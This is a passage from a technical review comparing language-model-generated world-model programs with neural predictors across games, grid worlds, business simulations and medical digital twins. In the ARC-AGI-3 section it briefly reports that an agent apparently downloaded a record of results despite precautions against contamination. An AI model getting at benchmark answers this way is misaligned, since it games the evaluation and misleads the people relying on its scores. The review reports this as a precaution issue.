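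Coverage doesn't test whether the probabilities are right. An observation model that indicates the correct door only half the time also has full coverage, even though listening would then give the agent no information. Curtis and colleagues acknowledge that the score rewards distributions that are too broad. Estimating coverage by sampling can also miss rare outcomes. Suppose the tank's record includes one overflow from level 2. The true program produces an overflow in 0.05 per cent of runs, so a thousand runs would contain none about 61 per cent of the time. The test would then reject the correct program but accept one that greatly exaggerated the risk of overflow.

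The learner starts with ten human demonstrations and then adds its own experience. Curtis and colleagues tested it on two classic puzzles and five small grid worlds, which they modified so that the language model could not recall them. In all seven, the learner matched or beat every alternative, including asking the language model for each action, copying the demonstrators' actions, and building probability tables from counts. An agent that learned only from the demonstrations walked into lava, because they did not show that lava is deadly, and one that learned only from its own experience rarely discovered what a key does.

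The transition programs covered every recorded outcome in both the training and test data. The programs for the initial state generalised poorly in the world with the locked door, where they covered 88 per cent of the training cases on average but only 24 per cent of the test cases. They allowed too narrow a range of starting positions, and an agent has to infer those positions when it can't see the whole room.

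A Boston Dynamics Spot robot also used the method to search for an apple. From ten demonstrations, the language model inferred that the apple was always on one type of furniture, so the robot looked there first. It searched more efficiently than a robot that treated every unseen place as equally likely. In the smaller of the two rooms, the comparison robot found the apple in all ten runs, so the method could only make the search faster there.

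Before the language model started, people chose the variables that make up the state, so a program could not represent a cause they left out. The learner also needs to see the hidden states after each episode ends. This was easy in the apple search, where only the apple's position varied and finding the apple revealed it. In general, Curtis and colleagues say, someone would have to label the states, add outside cameras or have the robot explore everything afterwards. PatchWorld does not need to see the hidden states because its programs maintain a belief based only on the text the agent has read.

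### Multiplying many small programs

A single program for a complex random environment is hard to write and repair. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with hundreds of small programs called experts. One expert might predict that a player who touches a skull dies, and another that pressing "left" on a platform sets the player's horizontal velocity to −2. Language models write ordinary Python more reliably than probabilistic code, so each expert is deterministic. The system turns each expert's prediction into a distribution by putting most of the probability on the predicted value and a little on every other value. If an expert makes no prediction about a feature, its distribution gives all values of that feature equal probability.

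The system then multiplies the experts' distributions. Let h be the history of observations and actions so far, o′ the next observation, pᵢ the distribution from expert i, and wᵢ its weight. Then

p(o′ | h) ∝ ∏ᵢ pᵢ(o′ | h)^wᵢ.

The symbol ∝ means that the products still need rescaling to add up to 1. Piriyakulkij and colleagues treat the features of each object, such as its horizontal and vertical velocity, as independent given the history, so they can rescale each feature separately instead of summing over every possible screen.

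Suppose the player presses "left" while standing against a wall. One expert predicts a velocity of −2 and the other predicts 0, each with probability 0.9.

| Horizontal velocity | "Left" expert | "Wall" expert | Combined, weights 1 and 1 | Combined, weights 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.003 |

With equal weights, the model predicts a near-even chance of moving or staying. With a weight of 2, the wall expert mostly overrides the other expert. Piriyakulkij and colleagues find the weights by maximising the probability of the recorded observations with L-BFGS, a standard numerical optimiser. They remove experts whose weights fall below a threshold, and repeat the process when new data arrive.

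The weights make these models harder to read than their individual rules. A weight is an exponent, so a weight of 0.7 does not mean that the expert is 70 per cent likely to be right. A reader also cannot tell from the 49 per cent in the table whether the game is random at that point or two rules conflict and the data have not established which should outweigh the other. The tank program states its jam probability in one place, but in a product of experts, a small probability can come from a real but rare event or from the noise that the system adds to every prediction.

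Piriyakulkij and colleagues handle hidden facts by giving the experts the whole history. For example, an expert can count how long a player has been falling, even though no single frame shows it. The researchers prefer this to a shared hidden variable because adding one would require revising all the other experts. This approach works when the hidden fact can be inferred from earlier observations.

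Tests of the system used two Atari games, Pong and *Montezuma's Revenge*. Each model began with a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames, then trained for at most 3,000 steps. The tests also included a variant of each game that rearranged the same kinds of objects, with no new demonstration. A Pong score is the difference in points when one side reaches 21. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must cross ladders and platforms to fetch a key, and a score of 100 means that the agent reached it.

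| Method | Pong | Pong variant | Montezuma's Revenge | Montezuma variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −20.67 | −20.00 | 0 | 0 |
| ReAct | −20.00 | −20.67 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder with planner | −17.00 | −19.00 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with planner | −12.33 | −13.67 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.00 | −18.66 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.00 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World did best with little data, but it still lost at *Pong* by about 12 points. PPO, the neural method, needed more than a million steps to overtake PoE-World at *Pong*, then became far better. PPO never scored in *Montezuma's Revenge*. For that game, PoE-World wrote more than 4,000 lines of code, while WorldCoder wrote fewer than 100 and its program wrongly let the player fly around the map. On random test frames from the game, PoE-World predicted the next observation exactly 31 per cent of the time and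 WorldCoder 10 per cent.

The model used for *Montezuma's Revenge* also includes hard constraints, which give physically impossible scenes a probability of zero. Without them, planning succeeded in two of nine tries on each version of the game. With them, it succeeded in five of nine on the original and four of nine on the variant. The constraints barely changed the accuracy of single-step predictions, which rose from 30 to 31 per cent on the original game. Piriyakulkij and colleagues suggest that the constraints make bad predictions usable for planning without correcting them.

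PoE-World learns from lists of objects that a separate program, OCAtari, extracts from each screen image. The researchers had to correct OCAtari by hand for each game, which is why they tested only two. The model's variables are therefore the ones that people set up OCAtari to extract.

### Laws with preconditions

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, someone first demonstrated the game's main mechanics. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) instead examines how much an agent can learn from a single unguided episode of a survival game in which it can die. Its system, OneLife, uses a version of the game Crafter, which has zombies, tools and many chance events. A language model explores only to discover how the world works. It gets general hints about the genre, such as that hostile creatures exist, but no specific rules. The system then compares each pair of successive states and prompts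 a language model to write a small law for each change.

In OneLife, every law has a precondition and an effect. The precondition determines whether the law applies to the current state and action, and the effect gives probabilities for a few attributes, such as a zombie's position. OneLife multiplies the weighted predictions of the laws that apply, much as PoE-World does. Fitting reduces the weights of laws that predict badly. When a zombie moves while the player walks, only the laws for those two movements are used, so the weight of an inventory law doesn't change.

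Khan and colleagues test the model in short scripted scenarios that cover the game's main mechanics, because random play would rarely reach some of them. The model must rank the true next state above six to ten false ones, each of which breaks a rule of the game, for instance by producing a tool without the materials. The table gives the share of cases in which the true state ranked first.

| Model | True state ranked first |
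|---|---|
| OneLife | 18.7% |
| OneLife's laws without fitted weights | 13.0% |
| OneLife's laws with PoE-World's fitting method | 10.8% |
| Random ranking | 8.5% |
| WorldCoder | 0.0% |

WorldCoder's deterministic program scored zero in a random world. OneLife did better than the PoE-World version in 16 of 23 scenarios, but it still ranked a rule-breaking state first, or failed to distinguish it from the true state, more than 80% of the time. Its fitted weights also didn't improve the states it generated, which were about as far from the real ones as those generated with unweighted laws.

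Khan and colleagues attribute the PoE-World result to irrelevant experts, whose uniform predictions they say blur the combined distribution. But in PoE-World's formula, a uniform prediction multiplies every value's probability by the same number, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled, so it leaves the combined distribution unchanged. The gap could also come from the re-implementation, since Khan and colleagues had to give PoE-World's method their own laws and exploration data.

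To test planning, the researchers wrote a good and a bad plan for each of three tasks. In one task, the choice was between making a sword before fighting zombies and fighting at once. OneLife's model ranked the better plan higher in all three tasks, although some plans ran for more than 30 steps. Random guessing would get all three right one time in eight, so the result is only modest evidence. The test also involves chance but no hidden facts, because the modified game gives the program the complete game state.

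### Random events that depend on each other

PoE-World and OneLife both assume that different features vary independently once the past is known. This can produce impossible combinations. Suppose a café has a 50% chance of getting a customer each day, and sells a coffee on exactly the days when one comes. A model that predicts customers and sales separately can get both frequencies right and still predict a sale without a customer on a quarter of all days.

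*CASSANDRA* (Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2026) models such links explicitly. A language model writes code for the deterministic part of a business, such as paying for a new oven, and refines it against recorded transitions. For the random part, the system builds a Bayesian network, a graph whose arrows show which variables depend on which. It searches for the graph E with the highest posterior probability given the data D by maximising p(D | E) × p(E), the marginal likelihood times the prior. For the prior, the researchers ask a language model whether the graph's causal links fit a written description of the business, and use the probability it gives to the answer "yes". They approximate the marginal likelihood by taking the likelihood with fitted parameters and subtracting a penalty for each arrow.

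They compared this model with one that predicts each random variable separately. In a simulated coffee shop, planners using the full model finished 50 days with an average budget of about 9,950, compared with about 4,850 for planners using separate predictions. In a more complex theme park, 95 per cent of businesses survived 50 days with the full model and 29 per cent with separate predictions, over 36 runs each. Ordinary prediction error would not have revealed the difference. In the coffee shop, the full model had a slightly larger error for money, 128.8 against 126.1. A third model, which linked the variables in a chain of arbitrary dependencies, predicted customer numbers best, but planners using it earned the least, about 990.

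CASSANDRA's arrows are readable, so Lymperopoulos and colleagues could see that the search had found a real link that the description left out, from customer satisfaction to the number of customers that day. They also spotted a false link between the stocks of coffee and milk. But small neural networks compute the probabilities along each arrow, so a reader can see that satisfaction affects customer numbers, though not by how much. People also have to specify in advance which variables are random, and in the theme park they limited the network to predicting six. The system keeps only the best graph it finds. A safety argument that averages an estimate of harm over many possible programs would also need the other graphs and their probabilities.

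## How accurate are generated programs compared with neural predictors?

The answer depends on the measure, and papers use at least three. One-step accuracy, called transition accuracy for programs, is the share of single transitions a model predicts correctly when it starts from the real state each time. Rollout accuracy is how well predictions match reality after the model has run for several steps on its own output. Planner performance is the reward or win rate an agent achieves in the real environment when it plans with the model.

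A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Li and colleagues give an example from WebShop, a simulated online shop, where a predicted page can be nearly identical to the real one but leave out the product the agent needs. The agent then buys the wrong product because of a tiny prediction error.

### How errors build up over a rollout

The table shows the share of rollouts that contain no error at several accuracies and lengths, if errors are independent.

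| One-step accuracy | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |
| Exact rules | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Neural predictors can be highly accurate in structured worlds, given enough data. Li and colleagues cite a study in which trained language models predicted single steps in two text environments, AlfWorld and SciWorld, with about 99 per cent accuracy. The researchers collected 40,000 to 70,000 trajectories for each environment. Accuracy levelled off at about 20,000 trajectories in AlfWorld and SciWorld, but was still improving at 70,000 in another environment, WebShop.

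Real errors are rarely independent, however. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes in total across 100 rollouts of 100 steps each, giving a one-step accuracy of 99 per cent. About 37 rollouts are free of error if the mistakes are scattered at random, compared with 90 if they all fall in the same ten rollouts. A program's prediction errors tend to cluster in the states where a wrong rule applies.

A single error can also spread or disappear. Suppose a model puts the three-floor lift on floor 2 when it is really on floor 3. If someone presses "down", a correct rule gives floor 1 while the real lift is on floor 2. If they press "down" again, the predicted and real lifts are both on floor 1 and the error is gone. In chess, by contrast, a misplaced piece can change every later move.

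### Ten board and card games

Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared two ways of using the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to play games. In the first, Gemini reads a game's rules and five recorded games and writes a simulator. A tree search then chooses each move by running 1,000 simulations with it. In the second, Gemini reads the same material and chooses every move itself. The researchers used ten games, including four they invented so that those four could not have been in Gemini's training data.

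For the five games that hide information from players, Gemini also writes an inference function. The function takes what one player has seen and done and samples a complete history that could explain it, including the opponent's cards. A test replays that history in the simulator and checks that the player would have seen the same things. Passing the test shows that the history is possible, but not that the function samples likely histories more often than unlikely ones.

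The table covers the seven games that end in a win, loss or draw. It combines 100 matches in which the program-based agent moved first and 100 in which it moved second. The last column shows the agent's results against an opponent that used the same kind of search with the game's real code.

| Game | Transition accuracy on test games | Won–lost–drawn against Gemini | Wins by forfeit | Won–lost–drawn against a planner with the true rules |
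|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100% | 5–0–195 | 0 | 0–0–200 |
| Connect Four | 100% | 200–0–0 | 3 | 97–103–0 |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe (new) | 100% | 182–17–1 | 0 | 125–75–0 |
| Generalised chess (new) | 100% | 200–0–0 | 189 | 67–60–73 |
| Backgammon | 99.93% | 200–0–0 | 200 | 15–185–0 |
| Quadranto (new, hidden information) | 100% | 166–26–8 | 16 | 17–10–173 |
| Hand of war (new, hidden information) | 98.1% | 68–118–14 | 16 | 51–133–16 |

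Lehrach and colleagues report that their agent matched or beat Gemini in nine of the ten games, but many of the wins were forfeits. Neither player received a list of legal moves, and a player that tried an illegal move lost the match. Gemini lost every game of backgammon this way and nearly every game of generalised chess. Being able to list the legal moves is an advantage of a correct simulator, but winning by forfeit is little evidence of better planning. The wins in Connect Four and generalised tic-tac-toe are stronger evidence for planning with code, since hardly any of them were forfeits.

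Matches against the true rules better isolate the program's mistakes. The results were fairly even in most games, but in backgammon the agent using the generated program lost 185 of 200 matches, even though the program had reproduced 99.93 per cent of the test transitions. This contradicts Lehrach and colleagues' statement that neither side clearly won in any of the perfect-information games. One possible cause is that the program had the wrong odds for dice rolls. Such a program might still pass the unit tests, which compare states, observations, rewards and legal moves.

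In Hand of war, the agent did worse than a player that moved at random, winning 66 matches and losing 119. Of its 118 losses to Gemini, 50 were forfeits caused by its own illegal moves or crashes. With another inference function, which guesses only the current state instead of the whole history, the agent beat the random player by 122 to 52, although transition accuracy was nearly the same, at 97.8 per cent. The poor results therefore probably came from the original inference function, whose quality transition accuracy does not measure.

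The remaining three games are scored in points. In Bargaining, the agent averaged 8.9 points to Gemini's 3.3 when it went first, and 8.8 to 4.7 when it went second. In Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker, it broke even going first and won 1.55 points per match going second. It also beat Gemini at gin rummy by about 120 points a match, but that win is misleading because Gemini forfeited at least 99 per cent of the matches. After 500 calls to Gemini, the simulator still got about a quarter of the test transitions wrong, and the agent itself forfeited 94 per cent of its matches against the planner with the true rules. Lehrach and colleagues say the gin rummy result should be read as a sign of Gemini's weakness, but the game still counts among the nine.

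*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), a later study, reproduced the advantage over direct play on tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. It also concluded that transition accuracy on random play does not guarantee that a program is good enough to plan with.

### A language model as the simulator

In those matches, Gemini was a player, not a world model. *Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) made a closer comparison on four Atari games. The language model Qwen3-Coder-480B wrote one complete program for each game. The paper compared these programs with PoE-World's product of small programs, and with a language model that predicted the result of each action without running any code.

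Another language model acted as the planner. Before each decision, it received a table predicting where each available action would put the player if held for 8 frames, or 16 in Skiing. To check these predictions, the researchers ran the same actions in the real game from the same state. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the player's position to the exact pixel. For reference, they also gave the planner tables made from the real game, which are always correct.

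The next table shows the results with Qwen as the planner. Accuracy is for the actions the planner chose. The results are game scores, except in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where they are subgoals reached out of eight.

| Game | Accuracy: language model | Accuracy: PoE-World | Accuracy: Mind-Studio | Result: language model | Result: PoE-World | Result: Mind-Studio | Result: real previews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
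| Alien | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Assault | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 63 | 42 | 84 | 21 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 5/8 | 5/8 | 5/8 | 5/8 |
| Skiing | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Mind-Studio's programs were the most accurate in three of the four games, and the language model's direct predictions were almost never exact. Yet in *Montezuma's Revenge* the planner reached five subgoals whichever source of predictions it used. In *Assault* it scored lowest with previews from the real game, which were at least as accurate as any of the predictions. Each result comes from a single run, so the scores probably reflect luck and the planner's weaknesses more than the quality of the predictions.

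Dong and colleagues repeated the test with four other planners and found 56 pairs of sources that differed in accuracy. The more accurate source did better in 16 pairs, tied in 28, and did worse in 12. Dong and colleagues call accuracy a useful proxy for success because the more accurate source did at least as well in 44 pairs, but that count includes the 28 ties.

Averages over actions can also mislead. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the language model was correct 99 per cent of the time for doing nothing and never correct for moving left or right. Mind-Studio's program was correct about half the time for moving left and right. When Dong and colleagues averaged over all the actions and all five planners, the language model scored slightly higher, at 0.22 against 0.19.

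In the same game, the program's errors seem to have been far from independent. On a session of random play, it placed the player correctly after one frame 46 per cent of the time. In a separate test on random play, it was right after eight frames 16 per cent of the time. If errors were independent, that figure would have been only 0.2 per cent. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the program was reliable in some situations and wrong in others. When Dong and colleagues removed a file that described the game's objects, controls and walls, the program's one-frame accuracy fell to 24 per cent.

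### A trained neural world model on the same tasks

*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) compares Pinductor, the paper's system for writing programs, with DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system that trains a neural world model and uses its predictions to train a policy. Pinductor has a language model write the same four programs as the method of Curtis and colleagues, but it has no access to the hidden states, even after an episode ends.

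Pinductor therefore scores a draft by comparing the observations it predicts with what the agent saw. It simulates many guesses about the hidden state, and a guess whose prediction is at distance d from the real observation receives a weight proportional to e^(−d/κ), where κ sets the tolerance. Because near misses get some weight, the score shows the language model whether a revision is getting closer. The repair prompt also points out situations where earlier drafts predict different outcomes.

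Both systems started with the same ten demonstrations for each task. Pinductor then played three more episodes and DreamerV3 played 1,000. The tasks were five small grid worlds, a block-stacking puzzle and Minesweeper at three difficulty levels. Pinductor earned more reward in the grid world with lava and in easy Minesweeper, while DreamerV3 earned more in two other grid worlds, Unlock and Corners. On the remaining tasks, their average rewards were within 0.06 of each other.

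Six and colleagues describe this as 330 times less interaction. Counting the shared demonstrations brings the totals to 13 and 1,010 episodes, a ratio of about 78, which is still large. But the comparison measures only planner performance, so it does not show which system predicted the next step better. It also stops at 1,000 episodes, and in tests by Piriyakulkij and colleagues, the neural method PPO overtook PoE-World at *Pong* once it had enough data.

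Pinductor's planner caused some of the failures. On medium and hard Minesweeper, it did badly even with hand-written models that had the true rules. Errors in the programs caused other failures. In the block-stacking puzzle, Pinductor won 60 per cent of episodes, while the true models won 97 per cent with the same planner. Six and colleagues traced part of the gap to one rule about what the gripper does at the end of the row. The demonstrations did not determine this rule, and further play did not reliably correct errors in it. When the researchers sent the language model the same request for this puzzle 50 times, only 36 per cent of the replies contained an exactly correct program.

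Early tests on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, also went poorly. Some of the programs contained sensible equations of motion, and Six and colleagues suspect that the difficulty was finding the right numbers for them. Neural network training is designed to fit such numbers, whereas a language model revising code has to guess them or write a routine to estimate them.

### Does a capable agent need a program at all?

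ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of abstract, turn-based games whose rules and goals an agent has to discover by playing. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (May 2026), Sergey Rodionov tested a coding agent that kept a Python model of each game. The agent checked the model against everything it had observed, regularly simplified it and used it to plan. A helper program could compare each predicted screen with the real one and stop the plan at the first mismatch, so errors did not build up. The agent fully solved 15 of the 25 public games with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and eight with GPT-5.4.

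That design combined several ideas, so the results could not show which of them helped. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, separated them by testing four variants:

- The *textual* variant keeps a written description of the game.
- The *executable* variant also has to maintain a runnable model and planning code.
- The *simplification* variant adds regular prompts to replace special cases with shared rules.
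- The *verification* variant adds templates with a fixed structure and programs that replay every recorded action. The model must reproduce each settled screen exactly, cell by cell.

All four variants could run Python, so the textual agent could write short scripts and throw them away. The experiment therefore tested the value of a persistent program rather than the value of code in general.

Rodionov ran each variant once on all 25 public games, with two language models and two levels of reasoning effort, "high" and "xhigh". The score, from 0 to 100, combines the levels completed with the number of actions used, relative to first-time human players. The numbers in brackets are the levels left unsolved, out of 183.

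| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4, high | 34.16 (85) | 33.54 (92) | 30.60 (88) | 39.16 (78) |
| gpt-5.4, xhigh | 40.67 (71) | 44.72 (73) | 53.10 (59) | 53.72 (45) |
| gpt-5.5, high | 58.85 (36) | 51.16 (53) | 58.35 (34) | 65.64 (22) |
| gpt-5.5, xhigh | 72.51 (17) | 69.70 (17) | 73.09 (14) | 74.78 (12) |

Requiring a program did not reliably help. The executable variant scored higher than the textual one in only one of the four settings. In both gpt-5.5 settings it scored lower, by 7.69 and 2.81 points. Rodionov suggests that maintaining a simulator took effort away from solving the game. Simplification raised the executable variant's score in three settings and lowered it in the weakest setting. He thinks that repeated rewriting can damage a model the agent has only partly worked out.

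The verification variant ranked first in every setting, but its lead over the next best was as small as 0.62 points. It also used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens as the textual variant, weighted by price. Because it added templates and helper programs as well as replay checks, its lead cannot be attributed to the checks alone.

With one run per game, chance could account for the smaller gaps. In one game, the verification variant scored 4.76 with gpt-5.5 at xhigh but 85.93 at the lower effort. A score of 100 in that game at xhigh would have raised its average over the 25 games by 3.8 points, more than its lead over the textual variant in that setting.

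Rodionov then ran the textual and verification variants with a newer model, gpt-5.6-sol, after making the same updates to both.

| Effort | Variant | Score | Levels unsolved | Total actions | Weighted tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xhigh | Textual | 92.34 | 5 | not reported | 32.32 |
| xhigh | Verification | 98.97 | 0 | 8,347 | 90.75 |
| max | Textual | 95.97 | 0 | 10,111 | 30.60 |
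| max | Verification | 98.77 | 0 | 7,758 | 103.49 |

At maximum effort, the textual variant completed every level without a persistent program or replay checks, taking 41 per cent fewer actions than the human total of 17,135. The verification variant took even fewer actions and completed every level at the lower effort too, but it used about three times as many tokens.

All these games are public, and the benchmark's designers intended them as an easier demonstration set. Both gpt-5.5 and gpt-5.6-sol came out after the games, so the models may have learned about them in training. Rodionov hid the names of the games and the benchmark from the agents and blocked access to the web. In an earlier version of the set-up, one agent appears to have downloaded a record of results. Even with these precautions, a model could still recognise a game from its screens. Rodionov did not test the agents on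 the benchmark's private games.

### What the code adds and what the language model adds

The clearest advantage of code is that it applies a rule exactly and with little computation, as often as a planner needs. Two of the comparisons show this best because they use the same language model on both sides. Gemini won none of its 200 Connect Four matches against a search that used Gemini's own program. That search ran 1,000 simulations per move, which would be very slow if every step required a call to Gemini. In Assault, Qwen's program was right about 95 per cent of the chosen actions, while Qwen's direct predictions were right about 3 per cent. Code also allows exact replay, which may explain some of the verification variant's lead.

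The saving in data comes mostly from the language model's prior knowledge. DreamerV3 has to learn from experience that lava is deadly, while a language model has already learned this from text. Six and colleagues found that Pinductor did better with stronger language models and worse when they withheld information about what the task meant. But prior knowledge was not enough by itself. With a program written in a single attempt, the agent won 8 per cent of episodes in the lava world, compared with 83 per cent after repeated scoring and revision.

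Rodionov's results support the same conclusion. Replacing gpt-5.4 with gpt-5.5 raised the textual variant's score by 25 to 32 points, depending on the effort, while requiring a program changed the score by between −8 and +4 points. A strong agent can write a short script when it needs an exact calculation, so it gains less from maintaining a whole simulator. But a textual agent finishes a game with a description that can't be run by an interpreter or examined by a model checker, and ARC-AGI-3 scores don't measure that difference.

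## Does the method reach beyond games and small worlds?

Nearly all the successes so far come from games, puzzles and small simulated worlds, which share four conditions:

- The program receives the state as symbols, such as the position of each object, and not as an image.
- The world contains only a few kinds of object. A Minigrid room has little more than walls, doors, keys, boxes, balls and lava.
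- The rules are short enough to put into words, and the language model has often read about similar rules in training.
- Experiments cost little. An agent that walks into lava starts again.

Outside games, at least one of these conditions usually fails.

### Reading the state from an image

The lift program `step_b(floor, button)` can't read a camera image. Either handwritten code or a trained network has to turn the image into a floor number first. *Finite Automata Extraction* (2025) describes a system that learns programs from gameplay video. The system converts each frame into a grid of symbols, then searches for a program in a small purpose-built language called Retro Coder. The tests covered two games, Pac-Man and River Raid.

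*VisualPatchWorld* (2026) separates perception from prediction so that researchers can measure each one. One component turns an image into a scene graph, which lists the objects and how they relate, and a program predicts how the scene graph changes. If the system fails when given an exact scene graph, the program or the planner is at fault. If it does worse with scene graphs taken from images than with exact ones, the difference shows how much perception errors harm planning.

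A perception error can make a correct program give a wrong answer. Suppose a monitoring system runs the tank program, and its sensor reports level 1 when the level is really 2. The program correctly computes that a tank at level 1 can't overflow in the next step, but the real tank has a 0.0005 chance of overflowing in that step.

Errors also do damage while the language model is writing the program. Suppose the lift rises from floor 1 to 2 to 3, and the camera misreads the 2 as a 3. The record shows "up" leading from floor 1 to floor 3, and then from floor 3 to floor 3. To reproduce every transition, the program must include a rule for the jump. Once the camera correctly records a move from 1 to 2, no deterministic program can reproduce the whole record. Each reading belongs to two transitions, so a camera that misreads 1 per cent of frames corrupts about 2 per cent of the transitions.

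Even a perfect reading of the screen may not be enough. Dong and colleagues point out that the same visible state in an Atari game can correspond to different internal conditions.

Neural predictors might eventually supply the symbols. In *World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration*, Kotar, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 1.4 trillion tokens of internet video to predict any patch of a scene from any other patches. To find an object, they have the network predict what would happen if one patch moved, then group the pixels that would move with it. They estimate depth similarly, by having the network predict how the scene would look from another viewpoint. Neither method needs labelled examples. But a program's rules need categories such as "locked door", and grouping pixels that move together does not yet provide them.

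### Letting an optimiser find the numbers

Many real systems change continuously, and predicting them depends on numbers as much as on rules. GIF-MCTS, which relied on the language model for both, did badly on continuous control. A more promising approach is to have the language model write only the form of the equations. For example, the logistic model of population growth is

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K),

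where N is the population, r its growth rate and K the largest population the environment can support. A language model knows this form from textbooks, but it can't know r and K for the hares in a particular valley. An optimiser can estimate them from counts.

*Automatically Learning Hybrid Digital Twins of Dynamical Systems* (Holt, Liu and van der Schaar, 2024) presents HDTwinGen, a method for building digital twins with language models. A digital twin is a computer model of a particular real system that people use to try out actions. A person describes the system and its variables, and a language model writes a Python model with placeholder constants. The language model can also add a small neural network to any equation to correct what the equation misses. A standard optimiser fits the constants and any network to training data. HDTwinGen then scores the result on separate validation data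 and keeps the best few programs. A second language model compares them and suggests changes for the next draft.

The table shows mean squared error on test data, where lower is better. The Transformer is a neural predictor trained on the same records.

| Dataset | First draft | First draft, constants fitted | HDTwinGen | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer, untreated | 5,450 | 216 | 4.41 | 7.48 |
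| Lung cancer, chemotherapy | 292 | 31.2 | 0.089 | 0.348 |
| Lung cancer, chemo- and radiotherapy | 5,810 | 6.08 | 0.131 | 0.216 |
| Hares and lynxes | 338 | 353 | 291 | 716 |
| Plankton | 0.325 | 0.013 | 0.0000025 | 0.000037 |
| COVID-19 | 2,310 | 7.88 | 1.72 | 0.309 |

In the third row, fitting the constants cut the error by a factor of almost 1,000, so the language model's equations were a good start there but its guesses at the constants were close to useless. Holt and colleagues say that HDTwinGen had the lowest error on every dataset, but the Transformer had a lower error on COVID-19. Some of HDTwinGen's other leads are uncertain. For untreated lung cancer, its error was 4.41, with a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 8.07.

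Equations helped most when the test states lay outside the range seen in training. On a version of the lung cancer task with such states, HDTwinGen's error rose from 0.009 to 0.085, while the Transformer's rose from 0.026 to about 11,900.

HDTwinGen handles only systems that change continuously. *G-Sim* (Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to systems with whole-number quantities and chance events, such as patients arriving at a hospital with a limited number of beds. It fits the constants either by evolutionary search, which tries many sets of values and keeps the best, or by simulation-based inference, which trains a neural network on simulated runs to estimate a posterior over the constants. If the result still fits badly, the system describes the mismatch in words, and the language model revises the structure.

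Error here is the distance between the simulated and true distributions of the next state. With simulation-based inference, G-Sim's error was 0.35 on a COVID-19 task, compared with 3.30 for the Transformer, and 5.2 on a hospital bed task, compared with 199. On a supply chain task it was 1.22, compared with 2.29, but with an uncertainty of 1.68. G-Sim's results also depended heavily on the fitting method. When evolutionary search was used instead, the error on hospital beds was 101, about the same as for a first draft with no fitting.

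A fitted program can also predict the effects of changes that never appear in the data. Holt and colleagues simulated a lockdown by multiplying the infection rate by a number as low as 0.05. The program predicted the later, lower peak of infections, although the training records contained no lockdown. They then used the hospital program to plan how many beds to add and when to start a 20-day lockdown. The resulting plan added 2,500 beds, the same number as the plan made with the true simulator, but it started the lockdown on day 15 instead of day 10, and its reported cost was about 12 per cent higher.

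All three G-Sim datasets came from hand-designed simulators based on well-known models. A language model that reproduces the textbook structure may therefore start out nearly right, which is less likely with a real hospital. Holt and colleagues also warn that the posterior covers only the constants of the chosen structure, not the possibility that the structure is wrong.

### Real patients

Records of real patients are a harder test, because no textbook model generated them and nobody can run an experiment on a patient just to choose between two programs. Amad, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Continuously Updating Digital Twins using Large Language Models*, trained several models on 1,000 patient histories from the UK cystic fibrosis registry and had them predict the next three years. They repeated the comparison on simulated lung cancer. The models included HDTwin, a program produced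 by HDTwinGen, and CALM-DT, the paper's proposed method, which uses a language model directly as the simulator and shows it the records of similar patients.

| Method | Squared error, real cystic fibrosis | Squared error, simulated lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Assume nothing changes | 86.8 | 279 |
| Transformer | 83.1 | 116 |
| HDTwin | 69.8 | 80.6 |
| Predict from the most similar patients | 65.1 | 97.3 |
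| CALM-DT | 55.3 | 79.4 |

On simulated patients, the program did about as well as CALM-DT and better than the rest. On real patients, it still beat the Transformer but did slightly worse than looking up similar patients. The researchers used whichever number of neighbours worked best, which favoured the lookup method, but even so, the program's large advantage on simulated data mostly disappeared. The comparison comes from the group that developed HDTwinGen, though in a paper promoting a rival method.

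Amad and colleagues raise the further difficulty that the variables can change. The drug Ivacaftor became available for cystic fibrosis in 2012, and a program written earlier has no variable for it. CALM-DT's error for patients on the drug was 59.7 when the prompt only named the drug, 54.4 when it also described the drug's effects, and 50.4 with records of other patients who had taken it. A language model could presumably rewrite the program to include the drug, but the researchers didn't compare CALM-DT with a rewritten program.

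### A hundred planning domains

Most of the systems so far wrote programs for a handful of environments. In *TEXT2WORLD*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) test whether language models can write rules for many. They collected 1,801 files in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for planning problems, and narrowed them down to 103 domains with carefully checked descriptions. Like the laws in OneLife, each PDDL action has preconditions and effects. A precondition for pressing "up" in the lift might be that the lift is not on the top floor.

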